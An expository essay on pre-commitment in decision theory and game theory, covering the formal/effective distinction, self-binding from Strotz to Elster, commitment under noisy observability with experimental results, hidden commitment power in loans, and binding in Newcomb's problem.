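# Formal and Effective Pre-Commitment: Do Binding Acts Differ in Kind from Being Predictable?

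## What formal and effective pre-commitment mean

Pre-commitment means settling now how one will act later. A smoker does it by throwing away the last packet, and a builder by signing a contract with a penalty for late delivery. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, care about pre-commitment because a credible commitment changes how the other party behaves. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. Psychologists and economists care because people often know that they will choose badly when the moment comes. Decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose, encounter pre-commitment in problems where a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

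In August 2018 Chris Leong, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, distinguished two meanings of "pre-commitment", formal and effective. Formal pre-commitment is a recognisable act by which an agent binds itself to a later action. Leong's examples were rewriting one's own code, signing a legally binding contract and putting up assets as security. LessWrong's wiki entry *Pre-Commitment*, which Leong helped to write, lists much the same examples, but with public statements instead of the contract. If the agent sets it up well, such an act ensures that a rational agent follows through, though an irrational one may still not.

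An agent is effectively pre-committed to an action if it will necessarily perform that action, whether or not it has bound itself or knows what it will do. The idea rests on determinism, the thesis that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Determinism*, 2003). If determinism holds, a woman who will order tea tomorrow is effectively pre-committed to it tonight, even if she hasn't thought about it. Leong admitted that this seems weird. The agent learns of the commitment only at the moment of deciding, so from the inside it turns out, as if by magic, to have been committed to whatever it picks. If people instead have libertarian free will, the power to choose either way given the same past, nobody is ever effectively pre-committed to anything. Quantum chances would commit us to probabilities, such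 as a 90 per cent chance of ordering tea, rather than to single acts, but Leong set that complication aside for simplicity.

Determinism makes it necessary that if this past and these laws hold, she orders tea. It does not make her ordering tea logically necessary in itself, since a different past might have led to coffee. In symbols, with P for the complete state of the world at some earlier time, L for the laws, A for the act and □ for "necessarily", determinism implies □((P ∧ L) → A) but not □A. The actual past may include something she did to bind herself.

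### Self-binding before it had this name

Formal pre-commitment had a literature long before Leong's post. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible spending plan today will still follow it later, when nothing unexpected has happened in between. In Strotz's model a person at date τ values a plan by the sum

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt,

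where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the enjoyment it gives, and λ is a weight that depends on how far off the date is. The person can count on confirming the plan at every later date only if λ(t) = kᵗ, so that each further day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Most people, Strotz supposed, start out overvaluing what is close. Take weights of 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.4 for the day after, and a choice between a treat worth 10 tomorrow and one worth 15 the day after. Seen from today the treats are worth 5 and 6, so the person plans to wait. By tomorrow they are worth 10 and 7.5, and the person gives in.

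Strotz wrote that someone who expects to abandon a plan later can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for the later self. He thought people often did this, for example by joining Christmas savings clubs that pay poor returns. He took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to accept that one will disobey some plans and to choose the best plan that one will follow.

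In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) extended self-binding to dealings with other people. He argued that a bargainer who can no longer give way, and whose opponent can see this, may do better than one who still can. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

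The social theorist Jon Elster made Homer's Ulysses the standard example of self-binding. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Strotz had already used lines from the episode as the epigraph to his article. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that binding oneself takes more than firm resolve. A person must make one decision in order to make a later one more likely, and the first decision must set off some process in the outside world. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster no longer thought that constitution-making was essentially self-binding. He had moved towards the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that in politics people only ever try to bind others, and he pointed out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

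These writers all treated commitment as something a person does, but the term had another use in the same period. Fontaine's *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology* contrasts economists, for whom commitment resulted from a decision to bind oneself, with sociologists, who saw it more as a consequence of the social forces acting on people's decisions. Effective pre-commitment goes much further in the sociologists' direction, since any cause counts. That is too broad by ordinary standards. Fessler and Quintelier argue in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that a victim who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is coerced, not committed, because the victim took no step that changed the costs. Under determinism, though, both people were effectively pre-committed, the victim to handing over the wallet and the robber to demanding it.

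### Two claims that are easy to run together

The determinist claim is that every agent in a deterministic world is already committed to whatever it will do. The predictability claim is that formal pre-commitment differs from effective pre-commitment only in being easier to predict. The wiki entry makes these claims in consecutive sentences and links them with the words "in this view", as though accepting determinism meant accepting both.

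Some of Leong's readers objected that determined agents make no decisions at all. If we set that objection aside, the determinist claim is true by definition, given determinism and the meaning of "effective". The predictability claim needs a separate argument. Determinism implies that a bridge that will be standing in ten years is already certain to be standing then, but the steel cables still hold it up rather than merely making this easier to forecast. A deposit can likewise help cause a repayment. It is part of the past that, together with the laws of nature, leads to the act, and without it the borrower might have been effectively pre-committed to default.

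Suppose the person with the two treats foresees tomorrow's weakness perfectly. Under Strotz's strategy of consistent planning, they get the treat worth 10, because they know they won't wait. Under his strategy of binding, they get the treat worth 15. Their foresight is equally good in both cases, so predictability cannot explain the difference.

A person can be formally pre-committed to an act without being effectively pre-committed to it, so formal pre-commitment is not just an easily read kind of effective pre-commitment. Someone who signs a contract and later breaks it was formally pre-committed to performing and, if determinism is true, effectively pre-committed to the breach. If people had libertarian free will, effective pre-commitment would not exist, but they could still pay deposits, and the risk of losing the money would still give them a reason to perform.

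A defender of the predictability claim can fall back on a more careful version, which compares only agents who end up doing the same thing, one with a binding act and one without. Since both were going to do it anyway, the defender can argue, the binding act added only a sign that others could read. I think most of the predictability claim's appeal comes from this version, which is much harder to dismiss.

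 Determinism does not settle it either way, because determinism is equally true of both agents and so cannot tell them apart.

### Earlier, binding, legible

Formal pre-commitment has three features. It happens before the action it concerns. It binds the agent, either by removing a later option or by penalizing it so heavily that the agent will not take it. It is also legible, meaning that the party whose response matters can read it. A deposit held by a landlord has all three features, but an act can have some of them without the others, so what the binding act adds depends on which feature one has in mind.

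Ulysses is bound to the mast, and the Sirens don't need to know it, because nothing he wants depends on their response. A public promise from someone with no reputation to lose is early and legible but hardly binding. An agent that rewrites its own code may bind itself completely and still gain nothing in a negotiation if the others cannot check which code is running. An agent can also be legible without any earlier binding act. Schelling imagined a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The man has done nothing to bind himself, but he looks like someone who would carry out the threat, and a sophisticated negotiator may find that hard to imitate.

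Private resolutions are a borderline case. According to the LessWrong entry, a person who decides today to work on an assignment tomorrow gains an extra reason to do it, which is to keep a commitment to themselves. Elias Schmied goes further in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, arguing that telling yourself to get up early can cause you to do it, because a brain is a physical system whose activity now affects its state later. Elster's 1979 conditions reasonably exclude such resolutions, because people who need to bind themselves have usually seen their resolutions fail.

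Game theorists often measure binding by incentives alone. A commitment holds when the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain from breaking it. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. If the seller then asks $18,000, buying would leave the buyer $2,000 better off without the bet but $3,000 worse off with it, so the buyer refuses. The forfeit is large enough to deter the buyer at any price above $16,000, because the gain from buying is then less than $4,000. A $3,000 forfeit would have been too small, because the buyer would still have paid anything under $17,000.

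Schelling also saw that such a bet could fail. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A penalty that somebody can waive binds only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or persuade. Ropes and rewritten code remove the option itself, so there is no penalty to waive.

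One commenter on Leong's post suggested that "legible" would have been a better word than "formal". Another argued that people care about formal pre-commitment only to the extent that formality increases knowledge of effective pre-commitment. This is a plausible account of what observers want. A landlord, for example, wants to know whether the rent will arrive, and the deposit is partly evidence that it will. The argument fits what agents want less well. Ulysses wanted the ropes because they would hold, and replacing "formal" with "legible" would drop that feature from the definition without an argument.

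### Predictors, and a test

How legible an agent needs to be also depends on who is trying to predict it. Leong argued that for a perfect predictor, only effective pre-commitment matters, and formalities are unnecessary and possibly misleading. Humans, even detectives and good poker players, read one another far less well, so they ask for contracts. Fessler and Quintelier offer some support for this by arguing that signals are more reliable when they come from commitments with external penalties than when they come from a person's feelings and values.

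The main decision theories disagree about whether a binding act still matters once the predictor has made its forecast. Causal decision theory (CDT) says one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. That includes a past forecast, which the agent could have influenced only by doing something earlier. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and an act of the kind the predictor rewards is good news even when it comes too late to cause the reward. Functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of timeless and updateless decision theory, says one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Schmied puts this more plainly as doing whatever it would have been good to have pre-committed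 to, but doubts that this wording avoids the metaphysics in the end. A follower of CDT therefore has reason to pay for a binding act before the forecast, but one who hasn't done so has no reason to behave afterwards as if they had. A follower of FDT can behave that way without paying, which is also Leong's advice on Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle with a predictor.

We can test the careful version of the predictability claim by removing the binding act while keeping the final act and the observer's knowledge the same. We then check whether anything changes, including the other party's response, what each side ends up with, and what it is rational for the agent to do when the time comes. If nothing changes, the binding act was only a way of informing people. If something does, better information cannot be the explanation, because the observer knew just as much in both cases.

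The comparison has to keep the final act the same. Ulysses would have gone to the Sirens without the ropes, so he should be compared with a captain whom the song does not tempt, rather than with an unbound Ulysses. Fessler and Quintelier describe such people: someone with a strong, purely subjective commitment, based on how they value the course of action itself, needs no outside deterrent because their present ranking of the options already predicts every later one. The two captains are equally good for a merchant waiting for the cargo, provided the merchant is equally sure of both. They still differ in what they can do on board, since only the untempted captain could turn the ship if he wanted to.

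## Binding moves that others see badly or not at all

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarises Schelling's two conditions for a commitment to give an agent an advantage over a rival: the agent must be unable to reverse it, and news of it must reliably reach the rival. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. One driver wrenches off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Nobody can undo that in time, so a rival who sees it can avoid a crash only by swerving.

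Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −10 for a crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gets 1, because the rival sees it and swerves. If the rival is looking at the radio instead, the missing wheel doesn't change what the rival does. Say that such rivals swerve nine times in ten. Going straight then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and swerving earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1. The driver without a wheel therefore does no better than one who kept it, and can no longer turn at the last moment if the rival keeps coming.

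Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, set up much the same contrast in a Copenhagen laboratory. Two people, A and B, had 100 points to divide. A made a demand, then B did, and if the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Before A's turn, B could irrevocably choose not to see A's demand. This move is binding because B can't then lower their own demand to fit A's. A learned of B's choice before making a demand in one treatment but not in another.

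When A knew that B would not look, A asked for exactly half in about 90 per cent of cases. The Bs who refused to look earned 46.3 points a round on average, against 31.2 for those who looked. When A could not see B's choice, A asked for about 60 points on average. Bs who had refused to look and asked for about half therefore often pushed the total over 100, and they earned 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked. These averages compare people who chose differently, so the gap is not purely the effect of refusing to look, but the rules of the game explain most of it.

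Participants learned this slowly. When A could see the move, fewer than 40 per cent of Bs made it at first, but more than 85 per cent did towards the end of the 15 rounds, and the average was 70.7 per cent. When A could not see it, the average was 18.2 per cent. Poulsen and Roos also ran a treatment in which B decided whether to look only after A had made a demand. Over time, Bs in that treatment behaved just like Bs who had decided earlier but unseen, so deciding first made no lasting difference when A could not see the decision.

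### Bagwell's game

Some moves are neither in plain view nor completely hidden, and the other party sees them imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, noted that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the next player observes the move perfectly, and tried to separate the two assumptions. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, after two classic models of firms deciding how much to produce. In Stackelberg's model one firm commits to its output before the other chooses, and in Cournot's neither firm can commit. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

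| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, C gives the leader exactly 1 point more than S, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays C as well, so both get 4. If the leader instead moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower's best reply to S is S, which gives the follower 2 points instead of 1, and the best reply to C is C, which gives 4 instead of 3. The leader therefore gets 5 points by playing S and 4 by playing C, and picks S. The only reason to play S is its effect on the follower. The leader loses 1 point directly by playing S, but gains 2 because the follower switches from C to S.

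Suppose next that the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which matches the leader's move 99 per cent of the time, and that both players know this. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. There is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain. If there were, the follower would attribute any c signal to the 1 per cent error and play S whatever the signal. But then the leader would do better to play C and get 6.

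If the follower is certain of C instead, the same reasoning leads the follower to play C whatever the signal, and the leader has no reason to do anything else. This is the only equilibrium left in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, and its outcome is the same as with no commitment at all. The argument holds however rare wrong signals are, whether one in a hundred or one in a billion. It fails only if there are none, because the signal c would then prove that the leader had played C, and the follower would respond to it. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small fee for observing the leader has a similar effect, with equilibrium payoffs identical to those when the follower cannot observe the leader at all.

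In the surviving equilibrium, the follower knows exactly what the leader will play and so ignores the signal. The leader is perfectly predictable and gets 4. A leader gets 5 only if the follower's reply depends on what the leader actually does, and a confident prediction can remove that dependence. This is awkward for the view that a binding act is useful because it makes the agent easier to predict. The follower can know the leader's move by predicting it from general knowledge of the game or by observing it, and here only observation helps the leader.

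### Van Damme and Hurkens's reply

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. If mixed strategies are allowed and the noise is small, the game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In this equilibrium, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. The follower always plays S after the signal s, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after the signal c.

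With 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower may see the signal c because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or because the leader played C and the signal was right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99. These probabilities are equal, so a follower who sees c thinks S and C equally likely. With this game's payoffs, the follower is then indifferent between the two replies and willing to randomise, playing S about 49 per cent of the time.

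The leader must also be indifferent between S and C. If the leader plays S, the follower replies with S with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.995, so the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.995 = 4.99. If the leader plays C, the follower replies with S with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.49, or about 0.495, so the leader earns 4 + 2 × 0.495, which is also 4.99. Noise has reduced the leader's payoff by only a hundredth of a point. Because the leader plays C once in a hundred times, the follower has a reason to take the signal c seriously, and this slightly unpredictable leader keeps nearly all of the advantage and does better than Bagwell's fully predictable one.

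*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes every equilibrium of the example at different levels of signal accuracy and finds that the favourable one exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. This threshold follows from the payoffs. The leader gains 2 points when the follower plays S but directly loses 1 point by playing S instead of C, so playing S must raise the chance that the follower plays S by at least a half. Even if the follower always acts on the signal, switching from C to S raises that chance only from ε, the probability of a wrong signal, to 1 − ε. The increase of 1 − 2ε equals one half when ε is a quarter. At that point the leader earns 4.5. With a less accurate signal, the leader earns 4, the same as without commitment.

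There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and earns about 4.01. We therefore need a theory of which of the three equilibria people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens built one that selects the favourable equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations that gradually adjust their behaviour and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Every process they studied could end at C, except one that requires implausibly well-informed players, and in typical cases C was the only long-run outcome. In one family of models, where people occasionally try a strategy at random, C prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level, so 1 per cent noise requires more than 100 players. This happens because each player would lose by changing course alone at the no-commitment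 equilibrium, whereas players in the mixed equilibrium are indifferent and so have no incentive to keep to exactly the right proportions.

More general results tend to support van Damme and Hurkens. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed that at least one outcome that rational players could reach with perfect observation can also be approximately reached with slight noise, except in games whose payoffs happen to tie in special ways. Kerschbamer proved that commitment keeps a positive value whenever information about the first move has a positive value for the later mover, and thought that this would usually hold outside textbooks. Bagwell's example fits this result, since the follower gets no use from the signal, having already made up their mind about the leader.

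### What people did with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller tested the question on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They used payoffs with the same structure, in German marks. If both players chose S, the leader received 4.80 and the follower 2.40, and if both chose C, they received 3.20 and 4.80. The students were split into three treatments of 40, with 0, 1 and 10 per cent noise. Everyone kept one role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. In the noisy treatments, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the right or the wrong signal on the outside.

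The number of leaders who chose S, out of 20 in each treatment, went as follows.

| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction does well only in the first round with 10 per cent noise, when 13 of the 20 leaders chose C. After that, leaders moved towards S. Oddly, more of them ended up choosing S with 1 per cent noise than with none. Huck and Müller thought that people in the noiseless treatment understood the game after two rounds and got bored, and that some then switched to C for a change. They thought that drawing chips and opening envelopes kept people in the noisy treatments interested.

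Since the 10 per cent treatment hadn't settled down after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 new people and ten rounds. Of the 11 leaders, 3 chose S in the first round, followed by 10, 6, 7, 9, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 in the later rounds. All eight who had begun with C switched to S in the second round, although four of them had just earned 6.40, the most anyone could earn. The same two people chose C in each of the last three rounds, and they said afterwards that C felt less risky.

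Followers in the noisy sessions usually obeyed their signals, although Bagwell's equilibrium requires them to ignore them. Those who saw s replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases. This need not have been naive, because with these payoffs obeying the signal is a follower's best policy as long as leaders choose S more often than ε and less often than 1 − ε. At 10 per cent noise that range is 10 to 90 per cent, and the leaders' choices were mostly well inside it. Against a follower who obeys, S earns a leader 4.48 marks on average and C only 3.52, so leaders had good reason to move towards S. To reach Bagwell's outcome, followers would have had to trust their expectations about leaders more than the signal, and nothing in the first few rounds gave them reason to be that confident. This may also be why the students did not follow the path that Oechssler and Schlag thought typical, since in many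 of their models the outcome depends on where the population starts.

The data are strong evidence against the pure-strategy prediction for people with some experience, but only weak evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's exact proportions. In the last round with 1 per cent noise, 95 per cent of leaders chose S, against a predicted 99 per cent. In the longer session, 82 per cent did so, against a predicted 90. Huck and Müller could not reject the prediction in either case, but their samples of 20 and 11 leaders were too small to reject many other predictions. The signal c was too rare in later rounds to show much about how followers mixed their replies. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), counts four versions of the game instead of the 1998 paper's three, and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

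In a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller tested whether followers gave way because the signal was accurate or simply because they knew that somebody had moved before them, and found that accuracy was responsible. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) had followers see either the leader's exact move or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their move, although they did not take full advantage of this. In practice, the value of a commitment seems to fall gradually as followers become less able to see it, without the sudden collapse that Bagwell derived.

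### When the promise is visible but its strength is not

Often others can see the committing act but struggle to judge how strongly it binds. A lender can read every clause of a loan contract without knowing what the borrower would lose by breaking it. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies parties who alone know their own "commitment power", roughly how little they are tempted to break a contract. In the setting Li examines, parties with more commitment power gain nothing from it.

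Li's main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate r, and an investor chooses an amount i to invest. The investment is worth 2i to the borrower, who owes i + ri in return. If the borrower doesn't pay, a court takes the borrower's assets, worth θ, and gives them to the investor. Repaying leaves the borrower with i − ri, and defaulting leaves 2i − θ, so the borrower repays as long as the debt is no larger than the value of the assets. The assets work like a deposit in that a borrower with more to lose can bind themselves to a larger promise.

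Investing i costs the investor i + i²/2, so an investor who is sure of repayment makes ri − i²/2 and does best by choosing i = r. The borrower then earns r − r², which is highest at a rate of 0.5. At that rate the investment is 0.5, the debt is 0.75 and the borrower earns 0.25. A borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer this rate, but if the borrower is known to have only 0.24, the investor would foresee a default. The weaker borrower does best to offer the highest rate at which the assets still cover the debt. Solving r + r² = 0.24 gives a rate of 0.2 and earnings of 0.16.

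Suppose only the borrowers know what they have. If investors took an offer of 0.5 as proof of large assets, the weak borrower would make that offer too, receive 0.5, hand over the 0.24 to the court and come away with 0.76. So the two borrowers cannot show which type they are by each making their own best offer. They might both offer 0.5 to a cautious investor, who expects the strong borrower to repay and the weak one to default. If nine borrowers in ten are strong, the investor's best choice is to put in 0.35. The strong borrower then earns 0.175 and the weak one 0.46, so both do better than 0.16, and the investor does better than with a loan at 0.2.

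This arrangement can be an ordinary equilibrium if investors treat anyone who offers a different rate as weak. Li rules it out with the Intuitive Criterion, Cho and Kreps's 1987 rule for interpreting unexpected moves. Roughly, if one type of person would lose by a surprising move whatever the observer came to believe, and another type could gain from it, the observer should not attribute the move to the first type. Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers a rate of 0.34. No investor would put in more than 0.34 at that rate, so a weak borrower who planned to default would earn at most 0.44, less than the 0.46 they already have. A strong borrower who convinced the investor would receive 0.34, repay it with interest and earn about 0.22, more than 0.175. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower is strong. Strong borrowers should then make the offer, so the original arrangement collapses.

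The trick works because a borrower who is going to default cares only about how much money comes in, while a borrower who is going to repay also cares about the interest rate and will accept slightly less money for a much lower rate. Li proves that this rules out every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same offer. In the arrangements that remain, everybody repays, and nobody can promise more than the weakest borrower could credibly promise. Both borrowers offer 0.2 and earn 0.16. This time the strong borrower cannot do better with a different offer, because any offer that would attract the strong borrower would attract the weak one at least as much, and the investor can reasonably attribute it to the weak one.

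According to the theorem, the proportion of weak borrowers doesn't matter. If one borrower in a thousand had assets of 0.24 and the rest had 0.75, all of them would still earn 0.16. It is hard to believe that real lenders would behave like this, and the most questionable step is the Intuitive Criterion. It assumes that an investor offered a slightly low interest rate will work out which borrowers could profit from offering it, and that borrowers count on investors to do this. Li regards the criterion as one of the weakest standard refinements, which is fair by the field's standards. But without it, equilibria in which strong borrowers do better remain possible.

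The loan is also a single transaction. Li contrasts the result with work by Marina Halac and others on repeated dealings, in which people keep their word partly because they value the continuing relationship. In those models, private information about their commitment power does affect the contracts they make. Li suggests that the difference may come from the repetition or from how those economists choose among equilibria, but doesn't settle which. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to one-off deals, such as deposits between strangers.

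A credit rating can help a strong borrower only by excluding weaker ones from the same grade. Li predicts that each borrower will get the terms suited to the bottom of their grade. A certificate showing at least 0.5 in assets would let a borrower with 0.75 offer a rate of about 0.37 and earn about 0.23, because investors could count on more of the borrower's assets even though the assets themselves had not changed.

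### Seen, and bound

Across these cases, the strategic value of a commitment depends on the other party seeing it well enough to respond. But an unseen binding act can still affect the person who makes it. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, Bs who bound themselves unseen earned about 12 points less than Bs who did not bind themselves. The act had changed what they could do, even though it had not changed what A expected.

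Li's borrowers show the same thing. If they had no assets and the investor knew it, any debt would end in default, so the investor would put in nothing and the borrowers would earn 0 instead of 0.16. The investor pays attention to the first 0.24 of assets because losing them would hurt the borrower, and a clearer view of a borrower with nothing at stake would not lead the investor to put in any money.

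A defender of the predictability claim can fairly reply that the other party responds only to what they believe. If a driver in a game of chicken threw out a spare steering wheel and secretly kept the real one, the rival would swerve just as readily as if the real one were gone. The difference would matter only if the rival kept coming, since the driver could still turn.

Bagwell's payoffs allow a closer comparison, in which nobody is deceived. One leader has already played S, and the move is irreversible and visible to the follower. Another has yet to choose, but the follower knows for certain that this leader will play S. The follower replies with S in both cases, and both leaders get 5. The act, the follower's knowledge and the payoffs are all the same, as the test for the careful version of the predictability claim requires. But the leader who has yet to choose would get 6 by playing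 C instead, because the follower's reply is already fixed. A bound leader doesn't face that temptation. Without binding, the follower's confidence is justified only if the leader has some other reason to forgo the extra point, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent could have one.

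## Newcomb's problem, before and after the prediction

Decision theorists have had most of that argument over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

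| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the player's choice cannot change which column applies.

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer receives R × $1,000,000 on average, and a two-boxer $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Neal (2026), puts these at $900,000 and $101,000 for 90 per cent accuracy. They are equal when R is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough to make this argument conflict with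 the argument for two-boxing. Nozick thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60 per cent everybody would take both boxes, but Neal thinks that many people would still take one.

EDT accepts the second argument, but CDT rejects it because R measures only what the choice is evidence for. CDT uses the same value of q, the player's probability that the opaque box is full, for both options. One-boxing is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

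### Binding before the prediction

Suppose the player hears about the game a day before the examination and can sign an enforceable contract to forfeit $2,000 for taking both boxes. Once the player has signed, taking the extra $1,000 would mean a net loss of $1,000. A predictor who knows about the contract will forecast one-boxing and fill the box. At 99 per cent accuracy, someone who signs can expect $990,000, and someone who will two-box can expect $11,000. Even a follower of CDT should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract, since signing it helps cause the predictor to put the million in the box. So nearly everyone agrees that a player who can bind themselves before the prediction should do it, whatever they think about the choice itself.

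*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) analyzes Newcomb's problem for agents that plan several steps ahead. A follower of CDT signs a one-boxing contract only before the prediction, because signing afterward would just cost them $1,000. A follower of EDT expects to one-box anyway, so they don't need a contract.

The agreement covers this predictor, but not everything that correlates with a person's choices. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the contract with a similar offer in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A follower of CDT would eagerly bind themselves to one-boxing but refuse to bind themselves not to smoke, because the predictor responds to what sort of chooser they are, whereas giving up cigarettes would do nothing about the lesion.

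The predictor's evidence also matters. Neal describes one kind of predictor, possible with present-day technology, that sorts people into categories and relies on how similar people have chosen before. He discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and leaves the box empty because such students nearly always take both. If that student had secretly signed a one-boxing contract the day before, she would have got nothing, while her two-boxing classmates got $1,000 each. Early binding helps only if the predictor can detect it, or can detect whatever led the player to it.

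### Two stages, and what binding does to a decision

In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess divided the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered the information behind the forecast. During this stage, the player can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and should commit to one-boxing. In the second stage, the player no longer has that influence and should take both boxes. The second stage may begin well before anyone fills a box, so a commitment made while the predictor is still going through its notes comes too late.

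Oddly, this advice implies that the same person, with the same wants and the same understanding of the game, should pay a fortune on Monday to be unable to do what they should do on Wednesday. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess accepts this, as does James Joyce, one of the leading defenders of CDT. Burgess and Joyce treat choosing before the predictor's information is complete and choosing afterward as two different decisions.

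Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe how binding oneself affects a decision. In their main example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another. If she takes infinitely many she loses the Garden of Eden, but each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest. An Eve who cannot influence her later choices therefore takes every piece. An Eve who can bind herself commits to taking, say, a million pieces and then stopping, after which she has no decisions left to make. Arntzenius and colleagues, who favour CDT, say that the first Eve loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality.

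*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". One is an extra option that takes the agent straight to wherever a given plan would have led. The other is willpower, the capacity to make a plan and carry it through. Meacham argues that only the extra option would help a follower of CDT or EDT. They would carry out a plan that agrees with their theory without needing willpower, and using willpower to carry out a plan that conflicts with it would mean that they had stopped following the theory.

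Meacham shows that the reasoning about Eve can't fully explain why one-boxers are richer than two-boxers. A two-boxer might use it to argue that two-boxers are rational but unlucky enough to have no way of binding themselves. But if the predictor made the forecast before the player was born, even a follower of CDT who can bind themselves at will never had a chance to do so in time, so they take both boxes and get $1,000.

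Schwarz states the difference in kind most sharply in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. On his account, agents who commit themselves turn their future selves into automata that are sure to take one box. The agent later takes one box without deciding to, because the only decision was the earlier one to commit. Schwarz concludes that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, although a rational agent may end up one-boxing. He also reads Arntzenius and colleagues as saying that ideally rational agents need the capacity to commit themselves in this way, which is a stronger claim than their 2003 draft makes.

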